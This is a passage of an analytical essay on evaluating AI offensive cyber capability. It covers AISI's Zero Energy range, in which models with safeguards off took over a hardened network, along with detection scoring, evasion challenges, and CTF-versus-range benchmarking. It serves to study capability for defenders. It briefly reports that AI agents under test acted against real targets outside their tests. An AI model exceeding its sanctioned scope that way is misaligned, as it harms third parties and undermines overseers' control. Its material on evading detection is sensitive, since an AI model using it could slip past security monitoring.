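The missing penalty for detection matters because models often retry failed steps. On The Last Ones, a model that tries a failing step fifty times loses only tokens, whereas in a monitored network each attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice. If every action independently had a 1% chance of alerting them, the model's chance of remaining unnoticed would be about 37% after 100 actions (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 0.7% after 500.

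Those figures are invented, and assuming that each detection is independent overstates the defenders' chances. If their software can't detect one kind of action, it will probably miss the same action fifty times, and the organisation in CISA's 2023 example missed everything. A noisy run on an undefended range is also poor evidence that the model couldn't be quiet, because stealth had no benefit there.

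AISI planned to move on to ranges with active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time incident response. Zero Energy was a partial step in that direction. It had much better security and some automatic protection, but nobody to respond to attacks.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as threat-modelled, which means the designers worked out how attackers might approach it and chose defences accordingly.

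The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. A forest is the outermost unit of Active Directory and can contain several domains. Because the forests are separate, an intruder who controls the corporate accounts doesn't automatically control the research accounts.

Other protections make particular stages of an attack harder:

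- Single sign-on lets employees use one central login, so there are fewer separate passwords to steal.
- Administrators have a dedicated workstation, which helps to keep their credentials off the ordinary machines where intruders look for them.
- Machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, so an intruder has more trouble reading or altering it.
- Endpoint protection, which is security software on individual machines, looks for malicious activity and can block it.

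This network is much better defended than the many company networks Grooten compared to an open-plan office in 2018. It is also harder than the small, weakly defended network of The Last Ones, although AISI can't quantify how much harder.

The models started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no credentials for any domain. AISI gave them only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering the password hash of that domain's built-in Administrator account. The network had no planted attack route, so AISI had no ready-made list of steps to score, but recovering the hash was a clear test of success.

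### What the three models did

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before its release. All three models had their cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
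| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solved runs | No solved runs |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Excluding that run is reasonable, though slower runs have more time to hit such faults, so excluding the affected runs can slightly favour a slow model. If AISI had counted the run as a failure, the score would have been 11 out of 12.

Twelve successes in twelve runs give a Wilson interval from 76% to 100%, so the success rates can't distinguish the two Astra models. But GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third of the older model's time and cost about two-fifths as much.

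The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Headlines reported this run, but the median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also compared the five hours with AISI's five months of work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares passing a test with building one. A fair comparison would need human testers to attack the same network.

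GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had applied the 50-million-token limit it uses for its harder short tasks, at least half of Astra's runs would have ended before the model finished. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

AISI was particularly struck by the models' methods, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that the work drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals, and cryptography.

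The target probably accounts for some of that change. On a range with a planted route, a model can succeed by recognising a familiar weakness, so it has little reason to start a research project. The models had few alternatives to research on Zero Energy. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, which suggests the newer models were also better at this kind of research.

### The foothold that AISI did not intend

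AISI meant the models to break into the company's externally reachable machines and work inward from there. But a configuration error in the range's router let the models' machine disguise its connections as internal ones, so the models could reach protected services and even the domain controllers without first taking over an external machine.

The models still had no login credentials, but AISI concluded that they had effectively started from assumed compromise. A test meant to include entry from outside therefore became partly an assumed-breach test. The models' starting access was close to that of Happe and Cito's model, which could contact every server but had no account.

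Because of the router misconfiguration, these runs don't show whether models could get through the outer layer as designed, which is what AISI wanted to know. The mistake arguably makes the range more realistic, since real companies misconfigure routers too and a real intruder would take advantage. It also shows how a network can be weaker than its design, because reviewing a plan doesn't reveal errors made while building it.

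OpenAI says that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. One criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. According to Thesis9, AISI believes its results support the rating. The runs are strong evidence that the models can devise new attacks and defeat a hardened target, but weaker evidence that they can carry out an attack end to end, because the models could skip most of the entry stage.

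To separate the two, AISI plans to start some runs in the next version of the range from outside the network and others with an existing foothold. This would allow a comparison of both starting points on the same network, which published results have lacked. If a model takes over the domain in 90% of runs from the foothold and 45% from outside, its chance of getting in is roughly 45% divided by 90%, or 50%. This estimate assumes that the foothold AISI grants is about as useful as the ones the model obtains for itself.

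### Other conditions that made the range easier or harder

Zero Energy differed from a well-run company network in several ways besides the foothold. The conditions below come from the accounts by Zorz and Thesis9, and the last column is a judgement of their likely effect.

| Condition | Likely effect on the models' task |
|---|---|
| No security team, and no human or AI response to incidents | Easier, since an alert led to nothing beyond what the software did automatically |
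| One group of Windows protections switched off, including one that guards credentials | Easier on some routes, with no effect on others |
| Software updates from before September 2026 | Easier if a route depended on a flaw that later updates fixed |
| A small network with no cloud systems or real users | Mixed, with fewer ways in but less to explore |
| No clutter from old systems | Probably harder, since neglected machines often help intruders |
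| No internet access | Harder, since the models could not look anything up |
| No human guidance | Harder than an attack with an expert steering the model |

AISI switched off the Windows protections because they did not work well inside the range, where virtual machines run within other virtual machines. Without runs with the protections on, nobody can say how much difference they would have made. The updates were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. A real company could easily be that far behind, but the NCSC now wants organisations to patch systems connected to the internet within hours.

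Some of the missing features could either help or hinder an attacker. Real employees leave passwords in shared folders and open malicious attachments, but they also ring the help desk when something looks odd. Cloud login services give an intruder another system to attack, but they often add a second set of alarms. AISI notes that a network with no cloud services is unusual today, so even a perfect score on Zero Energy leaves a common kind of network untested.

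AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or human help could improve the results. That is correct for this range, but success rates on real networks could be lower, since a real network may have a security team, newer updates and no faulty router. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### Scoring detection

Evaluators have begun to test whether models can avoid detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes short, well-defined challenges in simulated network attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once.

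That total combines all three areas, so it doesn't measure how often the model goes unnoticed. "At least once" is also a lenient standard for evasion. A model that evades detection in only 20% of tries would have a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five tries. Against real defenders, a failed first try could alert them and make the next four harder.

In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" category. The same model solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run. The FrontierCyber tasks differ too much from a company network for a direct comparison, but the results show that a perfect score on Zero Energy doesn't mean the model can beat every well-secured target.

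An evaluator who adds defenders to a range has to decide how detection should affect the score. Ending the attempt at the first alert is simple but would understate the model's capability, because defenders often fail to act on alerts, as in CISA's 2024 example. Human defenders who can respond are more realistic, but they are expensive and get better with practice, so later runs would be harder than earlier ones. Tests with software defenders are easier to repeat, but the score would then depend on the quality of that software as well as on the attacker's harness.

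A cheaper method is to record every alert during an ordinary run and ask security analysts afterwards what they would have noticed. This would show how visible the attack was, but not what the model would have done if someone had cut off its access halfway through.

Whichever method an evaluator uses, the times matter as much as the number of alerts. If an attack takes time T, and the defenders need time d to notice it and a further time r to shut the intruder out, they win when

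d + r < T

A security team that notices an intrusion after six hours and isolates the affected machines four hours later would stop GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which took 15.4 hours, but not its fastest run. A firm that reads its alerts only during office hours would not notice an attack that began at six on a Friday evening until Monday. At their median times, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish at about half past nine on Saturday morning and GPT-6 Astra early on Sunday afternoon.

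These times come from a range with no security team. A model trying to avoid detection would probably work more slowly, as human teams do, which would give defenders more time but fewer alerts. An evaluator could measure the effect of defenders by running the same model with and without them, and reporting how often it reached the goal, when they first noticed it, and what access it still had at the end.

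### The NCSC's response

The NCSC responded to AISI's results on the day they were published, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its Cyber Essentials scheme or Cyber Assessment Framework.

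The centre added that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. That seems plausible, but Zero Energy didn't test it, because nobody monitored the network during the runs. Detection would also help only if defenders responded in time.

The NCSC expects comparable abilities to reach models that anyone can download during 2027. It considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, so a firm may have to reconsider risks it once decided to accept. Its advice is to:

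- disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, and monitor and patch the rest within hours
- replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor
- use passkeys where possible and multi-factor authentication elsewhere
- keep tested backups and practise responding to incidents

Much of this advice is about keeping intruders out, a stage that Zero Energy's router error let the models bypass, so it rests on more than the new result. A week earlier, the NCSC had reported a marked rise since September in real attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the centre as saying that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the attackers' tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker, but that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A firm with a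 forgotten server on the internet is already exposed to such attacks, even if the attacker has no model that can do original research.

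## Whether these tests tell more than capture-the-flag tasks

AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. A CTF needs little more than a vulnerable server and a hidden string, so an evaluator can afford dozens of them for the effort of one range. That effort is worthwhile only if ranges reveal something about a model that CTFs miss. The verdict depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Criterion | CTFs | Ranges | Better format |
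|---|---|---|---|
| Telling models apart | Strong models bunch together near the top | Wider gaps, until models start to finish reliably | Ranges |
| Room before saturation | AISI's hardest tasks lasted about a year | The Last Ones lasted a few months after the first completion | Neither |
| Coverage of real attack work | Many separate skills | Exploring a network and linking one gain to the next | Ranges for whole attacks, CTFs for breadth of skills |
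| Diagnosis of failures | Which skill is weak | Where the attack stopped, but often not why | Both together |
| Precision and cost | Many tasks and cheap attempts | One or two networks and about ten expensive attempts | CTFs |
| Prediction of real intrusions | Unproven | Unproven, though closer in form | Unknown |

### AISI's short tasks

AISI's narrow cyber suite has 96 self-contained hacking tasks. AISI sorts them into four levels, from those for a data analyst with little security knowledge to those for someone with ten or more years' experience. It compares new models with old ones on 70 of the tasks, only eight of which are at expert level.

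No model could complete any expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that the first version of Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

In May 2026 AISI published results for the later version under a much tighter limit of 2.5 million tokens. The suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth after AISI removed the limit. These results are compatible with the earlier 73% because the model was a newer version and because a difficult task isn't always a long one, since it may need rare expertise but take an expert only an hour.

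AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap mainly so that results remain comparable over time. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the measure it uses to track progress.

### How a time horizon is computed

AISI computes that measure, the time horizon, by assigning each task the time an expert would need, running the model on the whole suite, and estimating how the success rate changes with task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would have an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it succeeds 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

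METR, which popularised the method for software tasks, fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b log₂ t − a))

Here t is the expert's time, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and a and b are the numbers that make the curve fit best. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

log₂ t₈₀ = (a − ln 4) / b

The number b measures how much harder a task becomes for the model when the task's length doubles. If b is 0.7, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about an hour.

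AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

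Other groups' data show similar growth rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Fast growth is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of AISI's tasks. But the three estimates use much the same method, so they would share any flaw in it.

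Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the February trend by so much that the suite can barely measure them. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours. If a model solves nearly every task up to that length, there is no drop in its success rate to fit a curve to, so the data can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 12 hours takes about 5.5 doublings, or 26 months at the February rate. The two newer models reached the end of the suite within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, partly because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model at the time.

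Adding a 20-hour range would not be enough to extend the scale reliably. AISI's two ranges would have supplied only two points, which determine a and b exactly and leave no third result to check the curve against. The ranges also differ from the short tasks in more than length. A model might fail The Last Ones because it lost track of which password belonged to which machine, a problem that a 20-hour exercise on a single program would not create. Evaluators would need many ranges of different lengths to separate the effect of length from the effects of these other differences.

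### The same models on both formats

The clearest evidence that ranges provide information beyond capture-the-flag tasks comes from AISI's July 2026 comparison of open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. For each open model, AISI looked for the closed model that matched it most closely.

| Open model | Closest match on the short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
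|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released five months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier |

The Last Ones range showed differences within two pairs of models that had performed alike on short capture-the-flag tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks at all four difficulty levels, but on the range it averaged 11 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell well behind it on the range.

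The low token limit on the short tasks doesn't explain this. AISI found the same matches when it allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used all 96 tasks. Chance might account for some of the five-step gap, since each model had only ten attempts at the range, but both open models would have had to be unlucky. AISI reports broadly similar results on its other ranges.

The result could also reflect how the models were tested. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and a harness that suits one model slightly better than another could matter more over a long attack than a short one. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

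The choice of test format matters to defenders because it changes the estimate of how long they have to prepare. Developers of closed models can monitor and ban users, but nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, so defenders have roughly as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones. That lag appears to be four or five months on the short tasks and about seven on the range. In AISI's internal tests, it was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

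CAISI and AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 offers another comparison, although its short test, ExploitBench, isn't a standard CTF. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and models are scored on how far they develop each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. The strongest American models were far ahead of both on each test, so the order was the same.

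An evaluator who ran only the range could miss a large difference between models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, so the range evidently doesn't require that skill.

### Short tasks and long scenarios from one evaluator

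Irregular has tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, on short tasks and long scenarios. The figures are average success rates, except in the last row, which gives the share of challenges solved.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
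| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: real products | 15% | 38% |

The newer model's success rate is more than twice the older one's on the multi-stage scenarios, but only slightly higher on the short network tasks, at 100% compared with 94%. The short tasks are too easy to show how much the newer model improved at them, since a perfect score could reflect a small improvement or a very large one.

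Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft, describes how the company builds the scenarios. Its staff study a real incident, work out what the attacker had to decide at each point, and turn the decisions into a branching diagram of possible attacks. They then build a new network in which an attacker faces the same decisions. Some scenarios include simulated employees who vary in how easily a stranger can fool them, meeting recordings that contain credentials, and monitoring tools that react to the attacker.

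These features address several gaps in The Last Ones, which has neither employees nor monitoring. But Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that they can't end up in training data, which means outsiders can't check how realistic the employees and monitoring are. The published comparison also includes only ten scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra solved nine of them at least once.

### A suite in which the order changed

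*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) combined existing CTFs, ranges and question-and-answer tests in one suite. Its results differ from AISI's, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing best on the CTFs and GPT-5 on the ranges.

| Model | Basic CTFs | Cybench, a harder public set of CTFs | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 46% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 28% | 60% |
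| alias1 | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 67% | 14% | 30% |

The reversal may not be reliable. There were only ten ranges, so the difference between 50% and 60% is about one range. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also used one type of agent for the CTFs and another for the ranges, and the change may have suited some models better than others. If the reversal were reliable, it would be a strong argument for running both formats.

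The exercises they call ranges are also quite unlike AISI's. They come mostly from public training sites, and the listed techniques include breaking into websites, guessing passwords and escalating privileges, but not lateral movement. Most resemble long CTFs more than company networks.

All the researchers work at or with Alias Robotics, the company behind alias1 and alias0, and the paper promotes alias1's balanced results. This commercial interest doesn't directly affect the comparison between Claude and GPT-5, but it is a reason to be cautious about the choice of tests and agents.

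The results suggest that ranges are better than capture-the-flag tasks at separating models that are good at single tasks but differ in how well they sustain a long attack. Ranges are less useful for separating the very best models, such as the two Astra models, which both have perfect records on Zero Energy.

### How long each format stays useful

Question-and-answer tests had the same problem before CTFs did. In CAIBench, GPT-5 scored 87% on a large set of multiple-choice security questions, and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, scored 88%. CTFs still separated the two models at that point, with GPT-5 solving 28% of the Cybench tasks and Qwen3-32B solving 10%.

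CTF scores then began to approach the maximum as well. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Cybench is public, so models may have seen solutions in training. But the success rate on Irregular's private hard tasks also rose, from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn, which memorised solutions are unlikely to explain.

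Ranges initially had more room to measure improvement than capture-the-flag tasks, but they lost it faster. By July 2026, about three months after a model first completed The Last Ones, CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed it. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on AISI's July chart, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Sol then failed on Zero Energy, but the next two OpenAI models did not.

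Scores on a single range are likely to jump abruptly to near the maximum because the range has one level of difficulty. A suite of 96 tasks contains easy and hard ones, so a model solves a few more with each small improvement. On a single range, the same improvements may make no difference until the model gets past a particular obstacle, after which it finishes nearly every attempt. Counting completed steps makes scores rise more gradually, but only until models complete most of the steps, as the strongest American models already did by July.

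Evaluators also need longer to replace a range. Ghanem pointed out in 2025 that the people who could build a realistic company network are usually busy defending one. Software can generate ranges from a stock of weaknesses, but he thinks it is poor at creating a coherent story in which, for example, a document on one machine reveals how another part of the network works.

In its April post on Mythos Preview, AISI warned that environments without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. Harder ranges are a reasonable response, but Zero Energy's results suggest that each new one may be useful for only a few model releases.

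### What CTFs leave out

CTFs leave out much of an intruder's work because people design them for players. Exploring a network is slow and often dull, and many leads go nowhere. Ghanem says CTF designers have little reason to include such work, although it may be where models and human attackers differ most.

He lists other common limits of CTFs. Most run on Linux, while companies rely heavily on Windows. The few machines in a typical task can all reach one another, so one scan reveals the whole layout. Tasks seldom include convincing false leads and almost never include monitoring to avoid.

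None of this is inherent in the CTF format. As Ghanem notes, an evaluator could add a Windows machine, some decoys and a monitor to a CTF. With enough additions, the task would become a cyber range that contains a flag. The practical difference is how much of an attack the model has to organise for itself. The label alone is a poor guide to that, as CAIBench's ranges show.

A suite of CTFs still covers more kinds of technical skill than a range does. AISI's tasks include cryptography, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), web attacks and finding flaws. A range tests only the skills that its routes to the goal require, so if stolen passwords are enough, a model's skill in cryptography won't affect its score.

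### Finding out why a model failed

CTFs make it easier to see which skills a model lacks. In Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra improved to 100% in two areas but stayed at about 50% in evading detection. A single range score would have hidden this weakness, particularly on a range where detection has no consequences.

A failed CTF doesn't show how close the model came to solving it. Ghanem describes several ways to measure this. Evaluators can award points at checkpoints, use software to review the logs, or have an expert give the agent hints to see how much help it needs. AISI calls the last method task-based probing. It is informative, but the results are hard to turn into a number because experts give different hints.

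A range shows how far a model got, but a long attack can stall for many reasons, and CTF results can help narrow down the cause. For example, GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6 got further despite showing similar skills on the short tasks. The likelier explanation is that GLM-5.2 was worse at organising a long attack, although the next step may have needed a skill that the short tasks don't cover.

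Irregular had seen the same pattern across models in late 2025. The models were good at writing commands, reading logs and proposing the next action, but they lost track of the network, drifted from the goal, or failed to change course when a route was blocked. CTFs mostly test what those models were already good at. Models have since become much better at long attacks, but distinguishing between these two sets of skills still helps diagnose where a model fails.

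CyScenarioBench is designed to record these failures directly, in categories that include losing track of context, choosing the wrong branch, planning towards a dead end and troubleshooting badly. Irregular acknowledges that the benchmark still gives only a coarse measure of how errors build up over a long attack.

### Precision for the money

The two formats have similar total token limits in AISI's July comparison. Five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, give 350 results and use at most 875 million tokens. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, a long task set on one network, give ten results and use at most 1 billion.

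Suppose a model succeeds half the time on both the range and the short tasks. Ten attempts at the range give a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76% for its success rate. The 70 short tasks give a narrower interval, from 39% to 61%, even in the worst case, where all five attempts at a task always end the same way and the extra four add no information.

The larger problem is that all the attempts are on the same network. A hundred attempts could establish a model's completion rate on The Last Ones quite precisely and still poorly predict how it would do on another company's network. The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones three times but never completed Cooling Tower. An evaluator estimating how a model does on company networks in general would learn more from ten attempts spread over ten ranges than from a hundred on one.

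Building ten ranges is the difficult part. The tokens for ten attempts by Opus 4.6 cost about $850, far less than several months of work by specialists.

Evaluators can save some tokens by deciding during testing how many attempts to run. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that ends sampling once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. Suites of short tasks should benefit most, because some of their estimates stabilise quickly. With only ten attempts at a range, there are fewer runs to save, and stopping early may miss a rare success. A model that completes a range 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of failing all ten attempts. AISI's tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

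### New flaws in real products

Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges with planted attack routes test whether a model can find a weakness that their builders already know about. Neither is a good test of whether the model can find an unknown flaw in a phone or database that millions of people use. Such flaws matter because the maker has no fix for them when an attacker first uses them.

Looking for flaws in real products is not a satisfactory test either. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the results depend on which product someone chooses, when they look and how lucky they are. A flaw may also be useless to an attacker because the affected code never runs in a normal installation.

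FrontierCyber is an attempt to make the search repeatable. Each challenge specifies a real system, a security objective and the model's starting access, tools and budget, but the builders plant no weakness and suggest no route. A successful attack usually reveals a hidden value, much like the flag in a CTF, so most of the novelty is in the target rather than the scoring.

The builders also plant details that reveal partial success. On a phone, for instance, they install an app with an unusual name, and the web browser should have no way to read that name. If a model with access only to the browser mentions the name in its reasoning, it has probably got past a protection, even if it never reaches the objective.

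Nobody knows how hard these challenges are until a model solves them, so Irregular predicts the difficulty and corrects it later. The first predictions don't look very accurate below the top category. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones.

GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. Another was in a component of a common browser, but the testers had switched off a layer of protection that an attacker would normally also have to defeat. Even when a test uses real software, the evaluator's settings affect what a success means.

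Real products also change, and once a maker publishes or fixes a flaw, a challenge that depended on it becomes a different test. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the suite and at about the same time, which would make a long-term trend like AISI's doubling time hard to calculate. Most of the described challenges concern a single product, so FrontierCyber complements a company range but can't replace it.

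### Prediction of real intrusions

Finding out which format better predicts real attacks would require comparing models' scores with their success rates against real organisations. None of the published results above include this comparison. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues concede that it would take long-term studies alongside human professionals, and AISI said in April that it would track how AI-assisted penetration tests perform on real systems.

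Some evidence suggests that skill at short tasks carries over to real software. XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, reported in 2025 that its agent had ranked first on the leaderboard of HackerOne, where researchers report flaws in companies' products. But finding one flaw in one website is close to what a web capture-the-flag task requires, so this result is weak evidence of whether an agent can cross a company network.

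Irregular reports that in the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025, a skilled team used a frontier model for much of an intrusion, while people chose the targets and made the key decisions. Mobile Europe reports that in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against real targets outside the test.

These cases confirm that models can do some of an intruder's work on systems that weren't built for testing. They can't provide a success rate, because nobody has a full count of failed attempts. They also can't show how a model would do against a typical company, because neither the attackers nor the agents chose their targets at random.

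The 2025 campaign shows how a low range score could make a model seem less dangerous than it is. No model had completed The Last Ones by then, but attackers still found a model useful because people supplied the planning and checking it lacked. CTF scores may be the better guide to attacks where people fill those gaps, and range scores to attacks that an agent runs alone, but one campaign isn't enough to establish either.

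A direct test would need companies willing to let models attack their networks under supervision. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 would be a good pair, since they tied on AISI's short tasks and were five steps apart on The Last Ones. If Opus 4.6 got further in most of the companies' networks, the range would have predicted a difference that the CTFs did not show. If the two did equally well, the five-step gap would probably reflect something peculiar to AISI's range or harness.

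## Where the comparison with a security test fails

AISI has already run frontier models against its own research platform, a system that nobody built as a target. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which AISI published in July 2026, describes a two-week exercise in which several models looked for ways past the platform's internal barriers. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access, so this was an assumed-breach test. AISI describes the platform's flaws and reports that its engineers fixed them, but it does not score the models.

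### Learning about the network or about the attacker

The target was a staging copy of the platform, a separate installation where engineers try out changes. It held no real data but had the same defences as the live platform, so the findings applied to both. The attacker aimed to gain rights that a researcher shouldn't have, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI tried three methods.

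| Method | What people did | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Source code review | Gave a commercial coding agent the platform's code, then checked its reports | The most reports marked "high" or "critical", many of them exaggerated |
| Automated probing | Built a test in which a model worked alone inside the staging copy | A serious misconfiguration that nobody had noticed |
| Human-led testing | Approved each of the model's actions and followed the best leads by hand | The same misconfiguration |

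Many of the flaws from the code review turned out to be harmless. Some were deliberate compromises by the engineers, and other parts of the code already handled some of the rest. The misconfiguration was real, and a five-step attack let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

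The exercise also tested AISI's alarms. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's actions. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of its aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use credentials. AISI does not report how quickly the alerts came, so the result doesn't show whether its staff could have stopped a real intruder in time.

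AISI could fix its platform without knowing how good the models were, because every model found something worth repairing. Similarly, a firm that hires professional testers assumes they are competent and learns about its network. An evaluator with a cyber range instead keeps the network fixed to learn about the attacker.

A range is therefore more like the exams that human testers take than like their paid work. Happe and Cito describe certification exams in which candidates get access to a practice network and have between eight hours and a week to reach a goal, such as taking over four of its five domain controllers. The examiner learns nothing new about the network from such an exam.

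Suppose we could put an attacker's skill *s* and a network's difficulty *d* on the same scale, with a chance of success of

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − d)))

An attacker whose skill *s* equals the network's difficulty *d* succeeds half the time. The success rate on one network gives only the difference, *s* − *d*. A client treats *s* as known and works out *d*, while an evaluator treats *d* as known and works out *s*. If either starts from a wrong value, the result is wrong by the same amount.

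For example, Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had expected the Zero Energy range "to hold for a lot longer". The models may have been more skilled than AISI expected, or the network easier. Both were probably true to some extent, since the router error made the network weaker than designed.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by running several models on the same network, because the difficulty is the same for all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy and both Astra models succeeded, so the Astra models were better at attacking that network, however hard it was. Range scores are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for measuring one model's capability in absolute terms.

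Measuring a model's capability also requires more evidence than a security test does. One successful attack was reason enough for AISI to repair its platform, but an evaluator needs many attempts to estimate a model's success rate.

### What one or two networks can stand for

A client that commissions a security test wants to learn about its own network. When AISI concludes that a model can attack small, weakly defended company systems, the conclusion covers thousands of networks that the model was never tested on.

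*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do. It is less clear how far the capability carries over to other settings. Evaluators can make statistical predictions about tasks from the same set as those they tested, but a single cyber range doesn't belong to any obvious set, because its builders chose every feature on purpose.

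Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let τ² be the variance of a model's true success rate from one network to another, and σ² the average variance of a single attempt on a given network. If an evaluator picks *k* networks at random and makes *n* attempts on each, the variance of the estimated average success rate is

τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

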